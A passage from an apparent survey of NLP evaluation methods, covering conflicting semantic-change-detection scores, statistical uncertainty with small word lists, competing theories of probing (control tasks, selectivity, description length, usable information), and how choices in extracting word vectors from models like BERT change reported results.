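Periti and Tahmasebi dealt with the conflict by running everything again. They tested four models in eight languages, always with the annotated uses and the last layer, and did no fine-tuning of their own. One of the models, XL-LEXEME, had already been fine-tuned on the Word-in-Context task, which resembles the annotators' task. With APD on English, XL-LEXEME scored 0.886 and BERT scored 0.563.

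The rerun's scores can't be used to correct the older ones. XL-LEXEME with APD on English scored 0.13 above its best earlier score of 0.757, while BERT scored 0.14 below its best earlier score. The models can be compared with each other only under the rerun's shared conditions. For example, using BERT's fifth layer instead of its last raises its English score from 0.563 to 0.684.

The older studies turn out to be more consistent when the comparison is between two measures within a study.

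| Study and model | English APD | English PRT | German APD | German PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutuzov and Giulianelli, fine-tuned BERT | 0.546 | 0.225 | 0.427 | 0.590 |
| Laicher and colleagues, BERT, last layer | 0.566 | 0.339 | 0.359 | 0.472 |
| Giulianelli and colleagues, fine-tuned XLM-R | 0.514 | 0.320 | 0.073 | 0.210 |
| Periti and Tahmasebi, BERT | 0.563 | 0.457 | 0.271 | 0.422 |

APD scores higher than PRT on English and lower on German in every comparison, even though the German APD scores range from 0.073 to 0.427. The study that reports 0.706 for APD covers only English, and PRT scored lower there too, at 0.423.

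PRT can beat APD on English as well as German. On GEMS, a second English list that Kutuzov and Giulianelli tested, PRT scored 0.394 and APD 0.243 with the same fine-tuned BERT. All the English scores in the table come from largely the same small set of words, so their agreement is good evidence about that set but much weaker evidence about English. Kutuzov and Giulianelli noticed that APD did better on lists where the human change scores were unevenly spread, but they had no explanation for this.

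Periti and Tahmasebi disagree and call APD the most effective approach regardless of how the human scores are distributed. In their own averages over all the benchmarks, APD scores higher than PRT for XL-LEXEME (0.751 against 0.693) and BERT (0.449 against 0.406). PRT scores higher for the other two models, multilingual BERT (0.395 against 0.371) and XLM-R (0.381 against 0.316). Which measure is better seems to depend on the model as well as on the words.

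### How much 37 words can show

A correlation based on 37 words is a rough estimate of how well a method would do on other words. Phan-Tat and colleagues show how rough with Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity whose error is approximately normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.563 and n = 37, z is 0.637 and the standard error is 1/√34 = 0.171. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for z of 0.301 to 0.973, which converts to a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.75 for the correlation. A common adjustment for rank correlations reduces the lower limit to 0.28. With the 46 words that Periti and Tahmasebi actually used, the unadjusted interval is 0.33 to 0.73. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the correlation would take about 720 words.

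The calculation treats the targets as a random sample of words, but the organisers picked words that historical dictionaries suggested had changed and matched them with others. The interval is still useful as a warning. XL-LEXEME's 0.886 has an interval of about 0.80 to 0.94, well above BERT's, so its lead is probably not due to the choice of words. That choice might, however, explain why BERT scores higher with APD (0.563) than with PRT (0.457).

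Chance doesn't explain the conflict, even though all five scores lie between 0.29 and 0.75. That interval describes how the score might vary with different words, and the studies behind the 0.571 and the 0.706 used the same 37. A pretrained BERT gives the same vectors every time it processes the same sentence, so two teams with identical setups would get identical scores, apart from small differences if one of them samples the uses at random. A short word list makes the score sensitive to small changes in the setup, as "ounce" shows, but something in the setup still has to change.

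The case was also noticed because the scores conflict, so it can't show how common such conflicts are in other research on meaning. It does show that scores can differ by 0.14 between two studies whose short descriptions of the method are the same. Researchers should therefore be wary of a new method that improves on a published score by that much, unless the older method has been rerun in the same setup.

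### Has anyone explained it since?

No later study seems to have explained the 0.706. Tahmasebi co-wrote both the study that reported it and the rerun in which it was called inexplicable, so the problem probably isn't just a lack of contact between the teams. In 2023 Card had asked for a careful replication of all the competing methods on all the available datasets, including how sensitive the methods are to their settings, and the 2024 rerun did part of this. In their 2026 critique, Phan-Tat and colleagues focus on the benchmark and don't try to reconcile the scores, but they do add evidence on preprocessing. In an earlier study, their models all did better with the official word forms and tags than with those of a modern parser, even though the official ones contain errors.

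In the neighbouring field of word sense disambiguation, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) introduces SenseBench, evaluation software that stores each model's raw answers and recalculates every published accuracy from them. Change detection studies could similarly store a change score for every word, so that readers could see whether "land" or some other word causes a gap between published scores.

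Much of this material already exists for the 0.706. *LSC AGG* includes result files and extracted vectors, and Periti and Tahmasebi have released their code. Someone could run the first team's program on only the annotated uses, then restore the parts of speech, and see when the score falls. Published code doesn't guarantee that a score can be reproduced, though. Kutuzov and Giulianelli couldn't reproduce another team's score of 0.510 on the GEMS list, even with that team's own code.

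## What a probe score means in theory

Since 2019, researchers have argued over how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model and how much from the probe itself, and have proposed several corrections. Most of their experiments use part-of-speech tagging, but the arguments apply equally to word senses and other properties.

### Five choices behind one number

Belinkov's framework, described earlier, leaves a researcher with five choices: the model, the layer, the probe, the probing dataset and the metric.

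*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) shows how much a probe's score can depend on the layer, the model's training and the type of probe. It tested ELMo, a 2018 model with one layer of static word vectors and two contextual layers above it. A linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the first contextual layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on a version with random weights above the same word vectors. The choice of layer therefore changed the score by 0.6 points, while training the contextual layers raised it by at most 0.9. The choice of probe mattered more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) scored 89.0% and a small neural network 92.3%.

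The amount of data used to train the probe has an even larger effect. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, trained probes on the same ELMo layers. On the first contextual layer, the average loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) fell from 0.74 with 461 training examples to 0.08 with 474,838. On Hewitt and Liang's own metric, selectivity, the second layer scores higher than the first.

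### The argument that a perfect probe can't rank models

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the premise that a probe should estimate mutual information, the number of bits that a representation R provides about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. If the two senses of "bank" were equally common, H(T) would be 1 bit, and a representation that always determined the sense would provide that full bit of information.

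Their next premise is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. No calculation on a sentence S can add information about T, so for any model f

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

They also assume that the model loses nothing. Different sentences always get different representations, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from the vectors. Recovering the sentence is itself a calculation, so the theorem also gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; f(S)). Both inequalities can hold only if the two sides are equal:

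I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S)

The same is true of every other model that loses no information, including one with random weights. An ideal probe would therefore give all of them the same score. That score would measure how much a sentence reveals about the property, and nothing about the models.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise. The assumption that nothing is lost is plausible for an encoder, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although this ignores rounding. The assumption fails for a single word in a decoder, because the word's vector leaves out the words after it. An ideal probe could therefore score lower on that vector than on an encoder's.

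Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new examples can't be lower than H(T | R), so a probe can only underestimate the information R contains about T. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest probe available, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

Pimentel and colleagues followed this advice in 11 languages, comparing multilingual BERT with static vectors from fastText. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the static ones. But for part of speech, the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They blame the limited training data. So in practice, even with a strong probe, a score depends partly on how hard the information is to learn from the available examples.

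### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge another view of probing, in which a model's contribution is to make information already in the sentence easier to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply with this view in *Conditional probing*. An encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the readable version, but the readable version is more useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Their view seems closer to what researchers mean when they say that BERT represents word senses, since nobody doubts that the sentence contains the clues.

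But how easily a probe can extract the information depends on the probe. Suppose a model stores the sense of "bank" in two numbers, each either 1 or −1. They have the same sign for the financial sense and opposite signs for the riverside sense. A small neural network can learn this rule, but a linear probe can't, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If another model stores the sense in a single number, the two models contain the same bit of information. They get the same score with the neural network, but the second model scores higher with the linear probe.

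*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) offers a way to narrow the choice of probe. If two sets of vectors differ only in their coordinates, for instance by a rotation, a suitable family of probes should do equally well on both. Linear probes meet this requirement for rotation and stretching because their weights can adjust to compensate. Other families can meet it too, so the requirement doesn't single out one correct probe.

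Ease also depends on the amount of training data. The following losses are invented and measured in bits per label for a property with two equally common values, so guessing gives a loss of 1 bit.

| Training examples | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 1,600 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A study that trains its probe on 400 examples would rank model A first, and a study that uses 800 would rank model B first. A's representations contain a simple but imperfect cue that the probe can learn from few examples, while B's contain a better cue that takes more examples to learn. Neither ranking is a mistake, but the claim that "A represents the property better than B" is incomplete unless it includes the number of training examples.

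Whitney and colleagues found such a crossing in ELMo. With 461 examples, the loss was lower on the static word layer (0.75) than on the second contextual layer (0.87). With 474,838 examples, it was lower on the contextual layer (0.09) than on the static one (0.17).

### Untrained models as a baseline

The simplest correction is to run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights and subtract the result:

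corrected score = PERF(trained model) − PERF(random model)

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. On the first contextual layer, probe accuracy for part of speech was 97.8% with ELMo and 95.7% with the copy. For semantic roles, it was 91.9% with ELMo and 84.4% with the copy, so most of the accuracy on semantic roles doesn't depend on what ELMo's contextual layers had learned.

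The copy kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so subtracting its score also removes whatever training contributed to those vectors. A study that randomised the word vectors too would have a weaker baseline and report a larger gain, so two "gains over a random model" may not be comparable.

The gap also varies with the probe. With a neural network probe, Hewitt and Liang got 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on the random version, which would suggest that the trained layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman had earlier found that trained models' advantage is clearer when the probe has less training data.

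### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang keep the model and change the labels instead. They randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and use that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "bank" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. The model can't have learned these tags from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

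| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network is also very good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to ten hidden units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12. Dropout, a common method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably help.

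Selectivity is harder to interpret when the representations differ. ELMo's second layer has a selectivity of 31.4, which is 5.4 points above the first layer. But it is 0.6 points less accurate on the real task, so its higher selectivity comes entirely from scoring 6.0 points lower on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words. That may be right, but a layer can also gain selectivity by making words harder to recognise, without representing parts of speech any better. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

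Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective method in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the doubtful assumption, built into control tasks, that the probe alone is responsible for the control score.

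The control task recipe also needs changes for many questions about meaning. If "bank" is the target word in every sentence of a dataset, every example would get the same random label, and any probe would score 100%. Belinkov adds that it's unclear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences.

Researchers can design a control around whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning. Its probes predict whether a state will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in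 all 50 main comparisons, so they weren't relying on position alone.

### Description length and the learning curve

Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online code length:

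L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | their representations)

Here pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the probe learns quickly, the later blocks take few bits to send, so the code is short.

Measuring code length helped on ELMo's static word layer, where a neural network probe was right 93.7% of the time on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task. The control task is easier there because each word has one vector and one random label, while a word can have several real parts of speech. The real labels still took only 173 kilobits to encode, against 302 for the random ones. Across the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, the real task had the shorter code in all ten but the higher accuracy in only two.

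Which model has the shorter code still depends on the size of the dataset, as the invented learning curves above show. Suppose Alice sends the first 100 labels at 1 bit each and then retrains the probe at each size in the table. The first 800 labels take 100 + 60 + 104 + 192 = 456 bits with model A and 100 + 90 + 140 + 200 = 530 bits with model B. The next 800 take 368 and 272 bits, which brings the totals to 824 and 802. So A has the shorter code at 800 labels and B at 1,600. A probe trained on all 800 labels already has a lower loss with B, but B's code is longer at that size because it includes the early labels, where B's loss was higher.

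Whitney and colleagues found the same problem in ELMo. With 461 examples, the static layer had the shortest code, but with 474,838, the first contextual layer did. This is compatible with Voita and Titov's claim that their measure is stable, because their tests varied the probe's design and random starting values, not the size of the dataset.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the target instead. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and then measures how many examples the probe needs to reach it, or how much excess loss builds up on the way:

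sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

L(n) is the probe's expected loss after training on n examples. Once the probe reaches the target loss, adding more data changes neither measure. If the probe doesn't reach the target, the researcher can report only a lower bound on each measure.

The choice of the target ε can still decide the ranking. With a target of 0.55 bits, model A needs 200 examples and model B needs 400. With a target of 0.40 bits, B needs 800 and A doesn't reach it even with 1,600. Whitney and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should fix the target and the probe. This would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the target was the right one.

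### Usable and conditional information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains is the expected loss of the best probe in the family:

H_V(T | R) = the lowest expected loss of any probe in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

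If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. With a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a document makes its contents readable, and a model can similarly turn a hard-to-read pattern into one that a linear probe can find.

Two studies that use different probe families therefore measure different quantities, even if both call the result "information about word sense". Hewitt and colleagues describe the family as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. They also point out that usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, however hard that probe is to find, so it doesn't measure how many examples the probe needs.

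They extend the theory to ask what a representation adds to a baseline B, such as the word's static vector:

conditional score = PERF([B; R]) − PERF([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the probe gets both vectors joined together, with zeros in place of R in the second case. Simply subtracting a baseline's score can miss useful information. Suppose a representation records only whether a word has its usual or its unusual sense. Across many ambiguous words, a probe given only that signal couldn't identify the sense and would do worse than one given the static vectors. A probe given both the signal and the static vectors could get every two-sense word right. Subtracting the baseline's score would make this representation look worthless, while the conditional score would show its full contribution.

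With ordinary subtraction, information about parts of speech appears to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. The conditional score shows that the information that fades was already available in the static vectors, while the information that comes from context lasts much longer. This result depends on the baseline, so conditional scores from two studies are comparable only if both condition on the same baseline.

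### Two layers under five measures

Results for ELMo's two contextual layers show how much the choice of correction matters. The table's accuracy and selectivity figures come from Hewitt and Liang, code length from Voita and Titov, the number of examples from Whitney and colleagues, and conditional information from Hewitt and colleagues.

| Measure for part of speech | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
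|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 96.6% | first |
| Selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | second |
| Online code length (shorter is better) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | first |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | 237,967 | 474,838 | first |
| Information beyond the static vectors | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | almost equal |

The code length and the number of examples come from neural network probes and the rest from linear ones, and the last row uses a different collection of texts. Despite these differences, selectivity is the only measure that clearly favours the second layer. If the first layer's advantage came only from word identity, it should disappear once the probe has the static vectors, and it nearly does. But the second layer still doesn't overtake the first, which suggests that the second layer's lead in selectivity has more to do with the control task than with parts of speech.

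### When the control score is below zero

Selectivity can also mean something quite different. Tikhomirova and Wulff predict human ratings of words, such as concreteness, and measure success with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a word's rating, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average rating. A perfect probe scores 1. One that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score. For the control, they shuffle the ratings among the words, repeat the whole procedure, and subtract the shuffled R² from the real one. The shuffled scores ran from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting them always raises the result. The following figures are invented but stay within that range.

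| | R², real ratings | R², shuffled ratings | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.52 | −0.35 | 0.87 |

Model A predicts the real ratings better, but model B wins on selectivity because its probe does so badly on shuffled ones.

A negative control score mainly reflects overfitting. When the predictions are unrelated to the true ratings, R² is roughly minus the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the ratings. A score of −0.35 means that the probe's predictions have about a third of the ratings' variance, all of it from noise the probe fitted in the training words.

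Hewitt and Liang's measure and Tikhomirova and Wulff's are both called selectivity, but they can move in opposite directions when a probe is too flexible. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences with the same random tag, so a probe that memorises well gets a high control score, which lowers its selectivity. Tikhomirova and Wulff use each word once, so memorising shuffled ratings can't help with the test words. A probe that overfits therefore gets a lower control score, which raises its selectivity.

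Subtracting a negative control score raises the real R², which may be defensible because overfitting presumably lowers the real R² too. But the increase is probably too large, because real ratings leave less unexplained variation for the probe to overfit. Xu and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to leave it out. R² corresponds to usable information for a family of linear probes, and usable information is exactly zero when the labels are unrelated to the representations. On this view, a negative control score is an estimation error, and a researcher could replace it with zero, which would put model A ahead again.

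The choice between selectivity and R² affects the results of Tikhomirova and Wulff, who report both. Their finding that an encoder's best layer is rarely in the last fifth of its layers is based on selectivity. With R², the share of cases in which the best layer is in the last fifth rises from 7% to 30%.

### Vector width and penalties

Overfitting is more of a risk with wide vectors. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe learns one weight per dimension plus a constant, or 769 numbers for the smaller BERT and 5,121 for Qwen3-32B. A linear classifier can perfectly separate any labelling of D + 1 points in D dimensions, unless the points line up in a special way. With 3,000 training words, a probe on Qwen's vectors could therefore fit random labels, while a probe on BERT's generally couldn't.

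Tikhomirova and Wulff used five-fold cross-validation on samples of 4,000 words, which leaves 3,200 for training each time. Their encoders all have 1,024 dimensions, while four of their five decoders have at least 5,120. Any difference in scores between encoders and decoders could therefore be partly due to the number of dimensions.

The usual protection is a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, which they used, chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

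Σ(y − w·x − b)² + α‖w‖²

A larger α pulls the weights towards zero and the predictions towards the average. Its effect depends on the scale of the vectors. If one model's values are all twice as large as another's, the probe can make the same predictions with weights half the size, which cuts the penalty to a quarter. The same α therefore constrains the probe less on that model, unless the researcher rescales the vectors first. Tikhomirova and Wulff used values of α between 1,000 and 10,000. A strong enough penalty would have brought the shuffled scores close to zero, so a score of −0.58 suggests that even these values were too low in some cases.

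Researchers could reduce all vectors to the same width, but that would change what the study measures. Extra dimensions can make a property easier for a linear probe to find, which is a real advantage if the study is about accessibility. Researchers could instead limit the probe and leave the vectors unchanged. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that it could use only ten combinations of ELMo's dimensions, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 97.0% on the real task and from 71.2% to 64.0% on the control task.

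### How many examples a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, try to calculate how much data is enough to compare two probing setups. They start from a textbook bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, a probe trained on n examples is less accurate than the best probe in its family by at most

√(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n)

where |F| is the number of different probes in the family. For a vector with D dimensions, they put |F| at 2³² × (D + 1), because a computer stores each weight as one of 2³² values. But the weights vary independently, so the number should be 2³² multiplied by itself D + 1 times. The difference is enormous. To keep the error within 0.05 with their δ of 10⁻⁸, their formula asks for about 38,000 examples at 768 dimensions and 40,000 at 5,120, so width hardly matters. The corrected count gives about 14 million and 91 million. Those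 figures are far too pessimistic to use in practice, since the bound covers the worst case, but they do show that the guarantee requires more data for wider vectors.

Zhu and colleagues ran simulations that don't rely on the bound and are more useful. They repeatedly drew test sets of different sizes and counted how often two probes differed significantly under McNemar's test, which is based on the items that only one of the probes gets right. They aimed for a significant difference in at least 80% of the draws. With 16,384 training items, 1,024 test items were too few to separate BERT from static GloVe vectors on recognising a sentence's tense, but 4,096 were enough. On a task about word order, 256 test items were enough to separate BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text. Even 16,384 test items weren't enough to separate a linear probe from a small neural network on the same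 task, and they treat that comparison as a tie.

Datasets about meaning are often much smaller. On the 455 test sentences for "bank" described earlier, BERT-Base makes only two errors with the nearest-average method. For a difference between two models to be significant at the usual 5% level in the exact version of McNemar's test, one model must get at least six sentences right that the other gets wrong, even if the reverse never happens. A perfect model would get only two more sentences right than BERT-Base, so no model could significantly outperform it on that test set.

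## Experiments that change how word vectors are extracted and compared

Probes and cosine comparisons usually need one vector per word, but a language model produces one for every token, at every layer, in every sentence. Several teams have kept the model and test fixed and varied only how they reduce those vectors to one. Some of these choices change a score more than using a larger model would, while others make almost no difference.

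### Twenty-four ways to take a word vector from BERT

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, extracted word vectors from BERT in 24 ways. They tested the vectors on five tasks: matching human similarity ratings, solving analogies, finding a word's translation, finding documents in another language, and predicting relations between words, such as antonymy. The tests covered English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, though not every task in every language. The models are now old, but researchers still face most of the same choices.

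| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT for one language; multilingual BERT | 2 |
| Context | the word alone; an average over several sentences | 2 |
| Special tokens (markers that BERT adds around a text) | leave them out of the average; include both; include only the opening one | 3 |
| Layers | a single layer; an average of all layers up to that one | 2 |

The total of 24 includes "a single layer" as one option, regardless of which layer is used. Vulić and colleagues also tried 10 and 100 sentences per word, and BERT has 12 layers plus its input vectors. Counting those options separately gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 25 = 450 possible setups.

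The choice of layers had a large effect. With single-language models, words encoded alone and no special tokens, averaging the top six layers instead of the layers up to the sixth lowered the mean correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.561 to 0.218. It also lowered the translation score from 0.432 to 0.230 and the document search score from 0.076 to 0.008.

The drop was smaller when the words had context. With 100 sentences per word and one layer at a time, the English similarity score fell from 0.513 at layer 1 to 0.361 at layer 9, then rose slightly to 0.390 at layer 12. This suggests that the upper layers do worst on words without a sentence around them, although the comparison is inexact because the earlier figures average over languages and layers.

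In a side experiment, Vulić and colleagues replaced the 12-layer English BERT with the 24-layer one, and the best similarity score rose from 0.518 to 0.531. Moving from layer 1 to layer 6 of the smaller model lowered the score by about four times as much as that gain. If two studies use different layers, a gap of a few hundredths between their scores therefore can't show which model is better.

Using 100 sentences instead of 10 helped only marginally, and including the special tokens consistently made the vectors worse. But the best range of layers to average depended on the task. English similarity scores fell as layers above the fourth were added to the average, while English analogy scores kept rising, so a range tuned on one task would be a poor choice for the other.

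### Word pieces, sentences and masks

When a tokenizer splits a word, the researcher has to get one vector for the word from the vectors of its pieces. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared four ways: the average, the smallest or the largest value in each dimension, and the last piece alone. The average worked best on four datasets of word similarity and relatedness. They report the same result for the other models they tested, including GPT-2, even though the last piece seems the natural choice for a decoder like GPT-2.

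Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces doesn't make up for a bad split, however. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) report that their probe failed to recognise "glutamate" as a biological term in a sentence about brain development, because BERT's tokenizer splits the word into "g", "lu", "tama" and "te". Splitting also differs between models. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that multilingual models consistently split the target words into more tokens than monolingual models did, so a study that compares them on the same words is also comparing different ways of splitting those words.

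The number of sentences sampled per word matters more for some test sets than for others. Bommasani and colleagues drew between 10,000 and a million sentences for about 2,000 words, or roughly 5 to 500 per word. On SimLex-999, a set of similarity ratings, the smaller BERT's best score rose from 0.457 with about 5 sentences per word to 0.501 with 50 and 0.513 with 500. On SimVerb-3500, which contains only verbs, the scores were 0.304, 0.349 and 0.395, so they were still rising when the SimLex scores had nearly levelled off. Within a sentence, only the nearest words seem to matter much. Zhao and colleagues varied how many words BERT was given on each side of the target and got most of the improvement from the first two to four.

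Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, hid each target noun by replacing it with BERT's mask token, then averaged the vectors at that position. The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT-Large. The WordNet task is to predict broad classes such as "animal" or "plant". Its score, mean average precision, measures how high the correct words rank.

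| Task | Word visible | Word masked |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet classes (mean average precision) | 45.6 | 66.5 |
| SimLex similarity (Spearman correlation × 100) | 58.7 | 41.0 |

The reversal makes sense, because if the word is missing from a sentence about a popular fruit eaten worldwide, BERT's guesses include bananas, apples and grapes. The resulting vector contains a lot of information about the category and little about how a banana differs from an apple, which helps with classes and hurts with similarity. Neither column is the true measure of what BERT represents about nouns.

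### Fifty-eight features in ten models

Tikhomirova and Wulff repeated this kind of comparison with newer models and many more properties. They used 58 properties from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Just under half are human ratings, such as how pleasant, concrete or familiar a word is, or how strongly people associate it with smell or with moving the hands. Others measure how quickly and accurately people respond to a word. At least 16, including the measures of word frequency, come from collections of text. Tikhomirova and Wulff selected 9,966 English words with good coverage on all the properties.

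They tested five encoders, including BERT-Large, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. They applied the three extraction methods described earlier (the word alone, a fixed question, and an average over 50 sentences) to each model. The ten models have a total of 350 layers and ten sets of input vectors, which gives 62,640 combinations to probe across 58 features and three extraction methods.

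Giving the word some context raised median selectivity (the probe's score minus its score on shuffled ratings) by 0.112, and all 58 features improved. Uncorrected R² rose by a similar amount, 0.106, so this result doesn't depend on the problem with negative control scores from the previous section. Averaging over 50 sentences consistently beat the fixed question, but only slightly, so Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest using the question in large studies because it needs only one pass through the model per word.

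Context also flattened the curve of scores across layers. Words encoded alone gave sharper and later peaks. When words had context, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its maximum through much of the network. On such a flat curve, a small change in the scores can move the best layer a long way, so the best layer is weak evidence of where a feature is encoded.

The last layer never had the highest selectivity for any combination of feature and model, although many studies use it by default. Tikhomirova and Wulff explain that the final layers serve the model's task of predicting words and may rearrange information in ways that make it harder for a linear probe to read, but they don't conclude that the information is lost.

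They judge that changing the extraction method affects results about as much as changing the model or switching between an encoder and a decoder. So if one study encodes words alone and another averages over sentences, the extraction method could account for all of an apparent difference between their models.

The order in which features peaked was more stable. Frequency and other facts about a word's use peaked in earlier layers, while pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning peaked later. Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated each feature's average position in each model and correlated these positions between models. With the 50-sentence vectors, every pair of models correlated above 0.30, and some pairs of models of the same type correlated above 0.70.

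The low end of that range is weak evidence. With 58 independent features, any correlation above about 0.26 would be significant at the 5% level, but these features aren't independent, since ten of them are counts of word frequency from different sources. The result still held when Tikhomirova and Wulff left out the features for frequency and variety of contexts. It was noisier for words encoded alone. So the claim that concreteness peaks later than frequency is safer than the claim that concreteness peaks at layer 20, although both rest on English words and linear probes.

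### Why studies put word meaning in different layers

Several early studies reached opposite conclusions about where BERT represents word meaning, partly because they tested for different things. Some tested for the meaning a word keeps across contexts, which is needed to say that "bank" and "lender" are similar. Others tested for the word's sense in a particular sentence, which separates a bank that lends money from the bank of a river.

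In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested the meaning that a word's vectors share across sentences. He reduced many vectors of the same word to their first principal component, the direction that captures the most variation. On SimLex, vectors from BERT's first two layers scored 0.315 and 0.320, and those from the last two scored 0.221 and 0.233. He also found that a word's vectors in different sentences become less alike in higher layers, even for words such as "the" that have hardly any distinct senses. The upper layers therefore add a lot of information about the sentence, which interferes with tests of the word's general meaning.

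Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, used the nearest-average method from the earlier "bank" example to identify a word's sense in context. Accuracy rose steadily through the layers to an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. This test depends on the vectors containing information about the sentence.

For shared meaning, Bommasani and colleagues found that the best layer depended on the number of sentences per word. With about 5, layer 1 of the smaller BERT was best on all four datasets. With about 500, the best layers were 1, 1, 3 and 4. In the 24-layer BERT, the best layer for SimLex moved from 1 to 15 as the number of sentences rose from 50 to 500, but the score rose only from 0.504 to 0.524.

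Their explanation is that vectors in later layers vary more from sentence to sentence, and averaging reduces this variation. A simple calculation shows how that can move the best layer. Suppose m is the variance between words that reflects their meaning, s is the variance from other stable properties such as spelling, and c is the variance that comes from individual sentences. After averaging n sentences, the share that reflects meaning is

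m / (m + s + c/n)

In an invented example, a lower layer has m = 1, s = 1 and c = 1, and an upper layer has m = 1, s = 0.5 and c = 10. The lower layer is better with 5 sentences, with a share of 0.45 against 0.29, but the upper layer is better with 500, with a share of 0.66 against 0.50.

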